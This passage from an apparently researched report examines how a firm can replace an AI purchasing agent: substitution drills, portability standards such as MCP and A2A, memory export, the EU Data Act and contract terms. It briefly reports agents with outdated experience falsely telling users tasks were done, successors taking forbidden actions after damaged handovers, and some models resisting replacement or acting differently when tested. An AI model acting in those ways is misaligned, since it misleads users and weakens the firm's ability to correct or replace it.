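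Sun and colleagues then replayed a set of damaged handovers. Restoring the full requirement, including who could approve the action and what to do in the meantime, cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85% to zero. Telling the agent to check its authorization cut the rate to under 2% but left the handover damaged, so a later agent without that instruction could still take forbidden actions. A drill should therefore compare the successor's understanding of the rules with the firm's policy, even if the successor breaks none of them.

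Habits can also pass from one agent to another. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. When a large Qwen model was given a small one's full history of shopping tasks, references to budgets and to checking its work appeared less often in its reasoning, almost as rarely as in the small model's. On average, the large model completed 24% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 30% with a summary.

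When the small model took over from the large one instead, it completed 29% of tasks with the large model's full history but only 15% with a summary. This fits Ganz and colleagues' finding that a strong predecessor's reasoning helps a weaker successor.

A firm can keep the full record, as Liu advises, without giving all of it to every successor. If the incumbent is weak or has bad habits, the firm can have another model write fresh notes from the record and give the successor only those.

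### What drills cost and what they miss

While the incumbent is idle, it learns nothing from the orders the successor handles. It also has to take the work back afterwards, so every drill on real work involves two handovers, and errors can occur in either. A late order could go unhandled if each agent's records list the other as responsible.

The successor could also damage the incumbent's memory. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained an agent's memory partway through a series of sessions. Memories that kept the original passages lost essentially nothing. But in one system that repeatedly rewrote its memory, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the share of stored facts lost by 64 percentage points. The successor should therefore work on a copy of the memory.

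Experience is valuable, but it can go out of date. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on calendar, task-list and email software that sometimes changed without notice. With incomplete documentation, agents new to a task succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with experience of the current version always succeeded, but those with experience of an older version succeeded only 23% of the time.

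Even when the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, compared with at least 88% for newcomers. The experienced agents repeated what had worked before, and in 347 of 348 failures they told the user that the task was done. A purchasing agent could keep filling in a supplier's order form the old way after the form has changed, and report every order as placed. A drill that substitutes a newcomer gives the firm a chance to notice this, because the newcomer's orders would go through.

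Short drills miss rare events. Suppose 30 things the agent knows each matter once a year, at random times. A two-week drill would test about one of them, and an eight-week drill about five. Replaying a whole year's orders would test all 30, but it can't show how a supplier would have responded to a different order. If the successor chooses a foundry that the incumbent never used, the records won't show whether its castings would have cracked.

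A successor may also pass the drill because it has unnoticed access to the incumbent's memory, for example through a shared account or a search index that includes the incumbent's private notes. The firm can check for this by planting a harmless invented detail, such as a fake supplier code, in the incumbent's private memory. If the successor uses that detail, the drill isn't testing the official records alone. Using the same model for both agents causes a similar problem, since the successor may share habits that the incumbent never wrote down.

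The benefits of drills can still be large. In the model of unrecorded knowledge, the purchasing agent had about 142 unrecorded items after two years, which would cost $1.2 million to reconstruct. If a drill at the end of each year had found and recorded half of the items still unrecorded, about 58 would remain, and reconstructing them would cost $0.5 million. R would fall from $2 million to $1.3 million. Over three years, the firm would then gain by replacing the incumbent if it fell short of its rival by more than about $430,000 a year, compared with $667,000 without the drills.

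The assumption that a drill reveals half the items is invented, and a real drill might reveal far fewer. Only one buyer at the pump maker can judge whether the successor chose well, so her time may limit how many drills the company can run.

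## Can standards make an agent's tools, memory and state portable?

A successor must be able to read the firm's records and connect to its systems before it can attempt a substitution drill. Standards help by giving different companies' agents a common way to do both. Portability is the degree to which a firm can move agent state to another model or provider and have it still work. Current standards make tools and instructions fairly portable, but they do much less to help a firm move what an agent has learned.

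The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, oversees most of these standards. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block gave three projects to the then-new foundation. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic AI Foundation*, reports that the foundation had 190 member organizations by June 2026.

### Tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for agents to use other software. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). With a shared protocol, a firm with five agents and eight systems needs one adapter for each agent and each system, or 13 in total, instead of the 40 separate connectors it could otherwise need.

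If the pump maker put an MCP adapter in front of its ordering system, an agent's request for 40 castings would look roughly like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "place_order",
            "arguments": {"supplier": "F-212", "part": "casting-80", "quantity": 40}}}
```

Another provider's agent could send the same request, so the firm wouldn't have to rebuild the connection when it switched.

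The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from July 28, 2026. The project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the number at over 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. One developer can download a kit many times, so these figures show heavy use but don't measure how many firms rely on MCP.

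Permissions are harder to move than connections. According to the project, developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which determines what each agent may access. The pump maker's replacement agent would need its own login, and someone would still have to decide whether to let it commit $50,000 without approval.

### Messages between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies pass work to each other. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version came out in March 2026. That August, the Agentic AI Foundation announced in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that it was taking over the project, which more than 150 organizations backed. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant with the agents inside apps.

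Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A simplified card for the purchasing agent might include:

```
{"name": "Purchasing agent",
 "skills": [{"id": "chase-order", "description": "Finds out why a delivery is late"}]}
```

The warehouse agent could read the successor's card and send it the same requests as before. But the Agentic AI Foundation points out that A2A does not cover how an agent does its work. Nor does it cover the private conventions that two agents have developed. If the successor didn't have the code that tells the warehouse to hold castings for inspection, its messages would omit the code and A2A would still deliver them.

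### Instructions and procedures

AGENTS.md is a plain text file that tells a coding agent how to work on a particular software project. OpenAI created it for Codex, and the public project dates from August 2025. The format has no required sections, according to Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*. By June 2026, its maintainers had begun drafting version 1.1. The pump maker might write a file like this for its price-list scripts:

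```
Run the price-list tests after changing any converter.
Do not edit files in archive/.
```

Many coding agents read the file directly. Claude Code has its own file, CLAUDE.md, but a single line in it can import AGENTS.md.

In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) had GitHub's coding agent do two tasks five times each, with and without a twelve-line AGENTS.md file. The file cut the median time by 27% on a vaguely worded task and by about 10% on a larger one. In the first single comparison on the larger task, the agent with the file had been 44% slower, so one trial would have been misleading. The test used one agent and one project, and doesn't show whether a different agent would benefit equally from the same file. Griffiths also stresses that the file can guide an agent but can't enforce anything. The pump maker should therefore enforce its $50,000 limit in the ordering system, even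 if the file also states the limit.

Agent Skills is a format for longer procedures. A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts and reference material. The file starts with a name and a description, so that an agent can decide whether it needs to read the rest:

```
---
name: dispute-invoice
description: Use when an invoice does not match the purchase order.
---
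1. Compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record.
2. Email the supplier with the difference and the order number.
```

Anthropic published the Agent Skills format as an open standard in December 2025. *The Agent Skills Open Standard* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the same files work unchanged in more than 30 tools.

However, a skill can load correctly and still fail. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" but heavily under-specified. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, notes that differences in tools, harnesses or the amount of text a model can handle at once may stop a skill from working after a transfer. The invoice skill, for example, would fail if it relied on a tool the new system doesn't have. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) mentions a checking program with 385 rules covering six agent platforms, which suggests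 how many details can go wrong.

Skills also tend to be distributed separately from the tools they depend on. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes a new specification, independent of the foundation, for packaging them together.

### Whole agents

Agent File is an attempt to put an entire agent into one file. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with memory, launched it in April 2025. According to Letta's *Agent File (.af)*, the file holds the model settings, instructions, message history, tools and the memory that the agent always has in view. Part of a simplified file might read:

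```
{"system": "You buy parts for a pump maker.",
 "blocks": [{"label": "suppliers", "value": "Harrow: do not buy castings"}]}
```

The file leaves out archival memory, the larger store an agent searches when it needs something, which is probably where the pump maker's several thousand supplier notes would be. The export also blanks out passwords, and other companies' software could load the file only "theoretically", after converting it. Agent File can therefore move an agent from one Letta server to another, but it does little to help a firm leave Letta. Adoption also seems limited, since Letta's directory of shared agents features only one.

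Van Bussel (2026), in *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)*, proposed a broader format in June. It shares its initials with the Agentic AI Foundation but is a separate project. The smallest valid file has only three entries:

```
{"sc_standard": "SC-006",
 "agent": {"name": "Purchasing agent", "goal": "Order parts on time at a fair price."}}
```

A full version would also list tools, a preferred model with fallbacks, and limits that the new platform must enforce. Its memory section covers settings such as the type of database and how long to keep entries, but not the notes themselves. A companion format would let an agent move to another platform partway through a task. Van Bussel submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. It is an individual draft, so it has no official standing, and it expires on December 27, 2026, unless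 van Bussel renews it.

### Why memory is the hardest part

A tool request means the same thing whichever agent sends it, but a note is harder to reuse because one model chose what to include and worded it for its own later use. Experiments with notes inherited from another model have had mixed results. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), for example, coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but best with their own.

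Systems also have no agreed way to record what a note means or what it depends on. Suppose the agent's memory contains the line "Preferred foundries: Ames, Birch, Cole" because each had no more than two late deliveries in the past year. If Ames then delivers late three times, the list is wrong, but a successor couldn't tell from that line that it needs checking.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *MemShift* using a year of invented emails, calendar entries and other records for each of 20 people. A memory system stored facts about each person, including conclusions such as who their important contacts were. Each item could have a key that recorded the definition and sources the item was based on, so that the system could detect when they changed.

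When the researchers exported the memory with its keys to another program, the new program worked as well as the original. Without the keys, it missed every later change. The two programs organized their data in the same way, so this was an easier test than a move between rival products would be.

Besides noticing a change, a model has to update the conclusions that depend on it. Four open-weight models got at most 25% of the affected definition-based conclusions right, while a program that applied the exact definition got at least 91% right. The pump maker should therefore export the rule for choosing foundries and the delivery records along with the list of names.

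Personal data makes memory even harder to move. An agent may have noted that a foundry's manager stops replying if anyone chases him twice, which is information about a person who never agreed to its transfer. Notes may also describe the firm's own staff. Crimmins argues that records of how employees reason resemble inferred personal data, which many laws treat differently from plain facts. Keys can make this worse because they may reveal which emails or meetings a conclusion came from. A firm may therefore have to remove some of the information that would make its memory most useful to a successor.

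### Import and export tools

The main AI assistants now offer ways to import memories from a rival, most of which work by copying and pasting. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt for getting their old assistant to list everything it remembers about them. They paste the reply into Claude, which turns it into separate memories. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Users who want to leave Claude can ask it to write out its memories word for word.

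Google's Gemini offers a similar prompt and can also import chat histories of up to 5 GB, but not project files. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the tools work only with personal accounts, so the pump maker couldn't use them with a work account. The same page says the tools aren't available in the UK, although Google announced a British launch in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

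ChatGPT users can download their chat history, which may contain more than the assistant's memories do. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory doesn't retain every detail.

Copying and pasting relies on the old assistant to report its own memory fully and accurately. That is a weak basis for replacing an agent, especially one that might resist replacement. No published test appears to measure how much survives a transfer between these assistants. Xu and colleagues compared their benchmark with the 15 most similar ones and found that only one tested exports even partly.

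A firm could measure what a transfer loses by asking the old and new assistants about 100 facts from its own records. If the old assistant answers 90 correctly and the new one answers 70 of those 90 correctly, the transfer lost 20 facts.

### Moving the purchasing agent

The table shows what would probably happen if the pump maker's incumbent agent and its successor both supported the current standards.

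| Layer | What transfers | What needs rework | What the firm may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (MCP) | Requests to the ordering, accounting and warehouse systems | Logins and any connectors that only the old provider offers | Workarounds that nobody recorded |
| Messages (A2A) | Ordinary requests between agents | The card describing the purchasing agent | Private codes, such as the one for inspections |
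| Instructions (AGENTS.md or similar) | The text | Passages written around the old model's quirks | The reasons behind the rules |
| Procedures (Agent Skills) | The written steps and the sixty scripts | Tool names and assumptions about the harness | Steps the old agent took out of habit |
| Memory (no widely used standard) | The text of the notes, if the provider exports it | The search index and links to the original records | Unwritten facts and what each note depended on |
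| Permissions (no automatic transfer) | The written policy | Spending limits and approvals | The track record that justified them |

Standards mostly reduce the cost of rebuilding connections, which accounts for $0.3 million of the firm's $2 million estimate of R. If standards cut that cost to $0.1 million, R would fall to $1.8 million. A memory format that prevented a quarter of the $1.2 million in early mistakes would save $0.3 million, which would reduce R to $1.7 million.

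### Public rules and standards

The EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch providers since September 12, 2025. Providers can require at most two months' notice and normally have 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. They may charge customers for their own costs of the switch until January 12, 2027, but can't charge for it after that.

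The switching rules were written for cloud services in general rather than for AI agents, but they cover software that a provider runs for its customers online, so they probably apply to a hosted purchasing agent. A customer can take data that its use of the service generated, directly or indirectly, which plausibly includes the supplier notes. The provider can keep its trade secrets and intellectual property, so it probably wouldn't have to hand over its hidden instructions or the model's weights.

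The Data Act also requires companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure to take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get equivalent results from the new service. Companies that provide finished software must export the customer's data in a common format, but they don't have to help the new service perform equally well. The pump maker could therefore receive every note it was entitled to and still bear most of the $1.2 million cost of early mistakes.

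In November 2025, the European Commission proposed looser rules for custom-made services and smaller providers under contracts signed on or before September 12, 2025. For example, a European pump maker that signed up for an agent two years ago could lose some protection if the provider had heavily customized it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Better ways to identify agents could make permissions easier to transfer. But NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so they wouldn't require a provider to export anything.

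### Could standards make things worse?

A standard can spread before anyone knows whether its design is good. MCP originally required a server to track each agent's session. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* says this design "broke the core tenets of modern cloud-native scalability". The July 2026 version removed sessions, but developers who had relied on them had to change their software. Such changes become more expensive as more people adopt a standard, much as the need to retrain typists made QWERTY harder to abandon.

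MCP's maintainers fixed the problem within two years, and they now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. A standard can also avoid locking users into a bad design by specifying very little. AGENTS.md, for example, has almost no structure. But a format that loose can't guarantee that two agents will understand a file the same way.

It may be too early to settle on a detailed format for memory, since Goyal and Ray used one designed for their own test. Until a good format exists, the pump maker can fall back on its original orders and emails.

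Providers could also follow a standard but withhold the valuable data. The pump maker's provider, for example, might support MCP and export every note as text, but keep the corrections, the search index and the record of which emails each note came from. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that whoever holds the fuller record of a relationship gains power over the other side. They propose giving both sides equal access to the records. Their paper is theoretical and mainly about consumers, but a firm whose provider holds its agent's history is in a similar position.

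Competition should weaken this tactic. Anthropic and Google built their import tools to win their rivals' customers, and another provider that wants the pump maker's business has a similar reason to make sense of a poor export. But it can't recover information the old provider never released. A substitution drill that used only the exported files would show how much is missing.

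## What should a firm own, limit and write into its contracts?

Standards can't make a provider release data, or stop an agent from building things that only it can use. A firm has to deal with both problems through its own rules and contracts. Economists have proposed remedies for entrenched managers and for hold-up, but most need changes to suit AI agents.

### Limiting what the agent builds

Because boards find it hard to judge each investment, Shleifer and Vishny expect firms to rely on simple rules such as capital rationing. Head offices often give each division a fixed budget, or approve only projects expected to earn well above the cost of capital. These limits stop some self-serving projects and give head office time to see how a manager performs before releasing more money, but they also stop some good projects.

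Even a badly chosen cap on investment can help. In the earlier worked example, the manager invested 196, which left the firm worth 56 after her pay. That value equals 18√*I* − *I*, where *I* is her investment, so the best cap is 81, which would make the firm worth 81 as well. Any cap between 36 and 144 would leave it worth at least 72. The best cap is below 100, the investment that maximizes value before pay, because a smaller investment also weakens the manager's bargaining position.

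A spending cap would do little to restrain an AI agent, because it can write a script for a few dollars. The pump maker could instead limit how many new scripts its agent may keep each month, and have a programmer check that another model can run and change them. It could also compare each script's benefit with what it adds to R. Suppose a script saves $1,500 a year but would cost $10,000 to replace, and there is a 10% chance each year that the firm will change agents. The expected replacement cost is $1,000 a year, which leaves a net benefit of $500. If a page of explanation cut the replacement cost to $2,000, the expected cost would fall to $200 a year.

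The comparison with capital rationing fails for knowledge that an agent picks up in its ordinary work. A division without capital can't build a plant, but an agent that isn't allowed to keep a script might do the same conversion from habit and never write it down, which would make it even harder for a successor to take over. A strict limit on notes would also make the purchasing worse, so the firm should review notes rather than ration them.

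### Choosing an agent with no stake in staying

A board can also avoid entrenching investments by choosing the right manager. The railroad in Shleifer and Vishny's example might have paid out its spare cash if the board had appointed a manager more committed to shareholders than to railroads.

With AI agents, a firm can do the equivalent by choosing a model that accepts being replaced. Zhang and colleagues found that models differ a lot in this respect. But a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and the firm has to choose again whenever the provider retires a version. Even if the agent has no stake in staying, the provider still gains from keeping the customer.

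Shleifer and Vishny add that when a firm chooses a chief executive, it also chooses a set of abilities, and therefore a kind of investment. The same applies to AI agents, whatever their motives, because they tend to build tools that suit their own strengths. If two agents buy parts equally well, the pump maker should prefer the one whose strengths are common among rival agents.

### Giving the agent less to lose

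Shleifer and Vishny's last remedy is to protect managers from competition for their jobs or promise them generous severance pay. They cite DeAngelo and DeAngelo's conjecture that shareholders might offer such terms to make entrenching investments less attractive.

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to severance is a smaller role or a promise to preserve its weights, like the one Anthropic has made for its models. The pump maker could keep its old agent for three months to answer the successor's questions, without letting it place orders. This would be useful even if the agent didn't care what happened to it.

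Severance pay works because managers want money and can sue if they don't get it. A firm could promise an agent a smaller role instead, but nobody knows whether the agent would value that, and it couldn't enforce the promise. Some agents also seem to resist replacement out of concern for the work, which promises about their own future wouldn't address. Job protection is an even worse fit, because a firm that guaranteed an agent's position would give up the threat of replacement, which may be its main means of control.

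### Owning the assets and fixing the terms

Under hold-up theory, a firm should own the assets that are specific to a relationship, because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. The pump maker should therefore own its agent's notes, scripts, test sets and logs, and keep them on systems it controls. But ownership won't make the notes readable or give the firm a right to the rented model.

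A long contract can prevent sudden price increases. But fixed terms may suit neither side once conditions change, as Klein argues happened with GM and Fisher Body. A three-year commitment to an AI product could also leave the firm paying for an outdated agent. A better contract would bind the provider for longer than the firm, for example by capping the price for three years while letting the firm leave at 60 days' notice. The provider would probably charge more for this. It also couldn't easily promise the same model for that long, so the contract should cover things that outlast a model, such as prices, access to records and help with a handover.

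The time to ask for these terms is before signing, when providers offer the introductory discounts that Farrell and Klemperer describe. The pump maker could accept a smaller discount in exchange for exit rights.

### Why a seller might invite a competitor

Computer makers and government agencies often used to insist that a chip have a second source, meaning another manufacturer licensed to make it. Intel licensed competitors for this reason but stopped with its 386 processor in the mid-1980s.

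*Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) uses an economic model to explain why a seller might agree to create its own competitor. In the model, a seller can commit to a price in a contract but not to quality, so buyers fear that a monopolist will let quality slip once they depend on it. Licensing a competitor makes the promise of quality believable, which may raise demand enough to cover the higher costs of having two producers.

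*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) is about buyers who must spend money on setup before they can use a product. These buyers know that the seller can raise its price afterwards. A monopolist can reassure them and earn more by arranging for competition to arrive later, but only if setup costs are large.

Suppose a service lasts two years, is worth $100,000 a year to the customer and costs the provider $30,000 a year. If the provider has no competitor, it will charge $100,000 in the second year.

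- If setup costs $60,000, the customer will sign up as long as the first year costs no more than $40,000. The provider earns $80,000 over the two years, and a competitor wouldn't increase that.
- If setup costs $120,000, the provider would have to pay the customer $20,000 in the first year. It may refuse, since people could take the money and never use the service. But if a competitor will force the second year's price down to $30,000, the customer will pay up to $50,000 for the first year, and the provider earns $20,000.

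A second-source chip did the same job as the original, but a second AI provider's model needs its own testing and may handle the same notes differently. The closest match to second-sourcing is an open-weight model that several companies can host, because the customer can change hosts and keep the model. Buying one developer's closed model through two cloud companies gives less protection, since the developer can still withdraw it.

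Different models do have one advantage over identical chips. Unlike a second copy of the same model, a different model can help if the first falls behind. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that getting multiple models was now the "number one idea" because the leading model changes so often, according to Vincent.

A second supplier may also make the incumbent less generous. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* notes that an incumbent facing later competition expects less profit, which affects its decisions from the start. An AI provider might offer a smaller first-year discount or send fewer engineers to help with setup.

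### When is a second provider worth the cost?

If *q* is the yearly chance of having to leave the incumbent, a second provider is worth its yearly cost *k* when

*q* × (reduction in *R*) > *k*

Suppose the pump maker could assign a fifth of its suppliers to a second provider's agent for an extra $150,000 a year, lowering R from $2 million to $0.8 million. This would pay if *q* were above 12.5%. But the firm should also consider cheaper measures. If yearly substitution drills cost $40,000 and lowered R to $1.3 million, they would pay if *q* were above about 6%. The second provider would be better than the drills only if *q* were above 22%.

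| Yearly chance of leaving | Expected yearly cost with no precautions | With drills | With a second provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | $105,000 | $190,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $170,000 | $230,000 |
| 30% | $600,000 | $430,000 | $390,000 |

These costs are invented, and *q* is hard to estimate. Providers retire models often, but most customers then move to another model from the same provider, so a firm is much less likely to have to leave a provider than to lose a model.

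The formula also leaves out bargaining power. Over three years, the incumbent could fall short of a rival by about $667,000 a year before the firm gained by leaving if R is $2 million, but by only about $267,000 a year if R is $0.8 million. A firm that distrusts its provider could therefore sensibly pay for a second one at a lower *q*.

### What the US government asks for

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), requires American agencies to include protections against lock-in in their AI contracts. These may include help with transferring knowledge, portable data and models, clear pricing, and rights to any code and models that the vendor produces under the contract.

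Other provisions would suit a private firm too. Agencies must run their independent tests on data that the vendor can't see. OMB encourages them to require vendors to restore the earlier version if a new one performs badly. Where practicable, agencies should decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as rising costs or worse performance. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on a plan for transferring data and on anything that could end its access.

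The memorandum does not apply to AI bought for national security systems, so it probably wouldn't have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for many agencies, has since written more specific terms. It released its first public draft on March 6, 2026, according to *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026). That draft treated prompts as government data and gave the government ownership of fine-tuned models (Jenner & Block, *AI for GSA Contractors*).

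A revised draft in June kept government ownership of data and custom work, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It would have required contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and to let agencies export their data in open or standard formats. Companies objected that the notice periods were unworkable and that the definition of custom work might stop them from reusing their own technology.

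*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA then adopted a clause that took effect on October 19. Contractors must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially worsen a model's performance or weaken its safeguards. If the government ends a contract because the contractor breached it, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. Will does not report whether the clause kept the June draft's ownership and export terms.

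Seven days may be enough time to suspend a model, but not to replace it. The liability cap is also low compared with what leaving could cost. Under a $400,000 contract, the cap would be $100,000, or 5% of the pump maker's R.

### Terms for the purchasing agent

| Subject | What the pump maker could ask for | What would remain unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | Ownership, and a current copy on its own systems | The provider's hidden instructions |
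| Memory and logs | Ownership, and regular exports with links to the original records | Anything the agent never wrote down |
| Fine-tuned weights | Ownership, or a license that continues after the contract ends | Weights that need the provider's original model to work |
| Withdrawal or replacement of a model | Notice at least as long as a tested changeover takes | Emergencies in which the provider has to act sooner |
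| Handover | Three more months of the old agent at the current price, and a set number of hours from the provider's engineers | An agent that answers badly or dishonestly |

A provider can obey such terms and still be unhelpful. In the model by Burnat and Davidson, the vendor makes its system just transparent enough to meet the buyer's visible requirement. Similarly, a provider that has to "export all notes" might send thousands of lines of text without saying where they came from. The contract could instead require that a successor model, using only the exported files, correctly answer at least 80 of 100 questions about suppliers. The two sides would need to agree on the model in advance, since the provider can't be responsible for a poor successor.

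In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. An AI provider could deposit connectors, harness code and a customer's fine-tuned weights in the same way. It would be much less willing to deposit its main model, which may be its most valuable asset. Even with the model, the customer would need computers that could run it and people who knew how. The contract would also have to name a model's retirement as a reason for release, because an ordinary bankruptcy clause wouldn't apply when a solvent provider retires a model.

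### How much specificity to accept

An agent that kept no notes and used only standard tools would be the easiest to replace, but it would probably also be a poor buyer. In the bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues, keeping notes roughly doubled Claude's success rate by its fourth attempt.

A firm should accept something specific to its agent if the yearly benefit exceeds the expected yearly cost of losing it. That cost depends on how often the firm will lose it and how much it would cost to replace. Suppose the pump maker's supplier notes account for $1.2 million of R, and the firm has a 10% chance of changing agents each year. The expected cost is $120,000 a year. Suppose the firm also fits its instructions to one model version's quirks, and has to redo $140,000 of work when the provider retires that version after 14 months. That also costs $120,000 a year, although the amount at stake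 is much smaller.

The notes probably save more than $120,000 a year across 400 suppliers. The fitted instructions would have to improve purchasing by $120,000 a year, which is a lot to expect from adjusting to one version's quirks. If the firm distrusts the agent or the provider, it should want a larger benefit from the notes or the instructions, because a higher R lets the agent and the provider get away with more.

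Some measures lower the cost of leaving without making the agent worse at its job. If explaining the notes and linking them to the original orders halved the loss, the notes' expected cost would fall to $60,000 a year, and the agent could still use every note. The pump maker should do this before it considers giving up anything that makes the agent good at purchasing.
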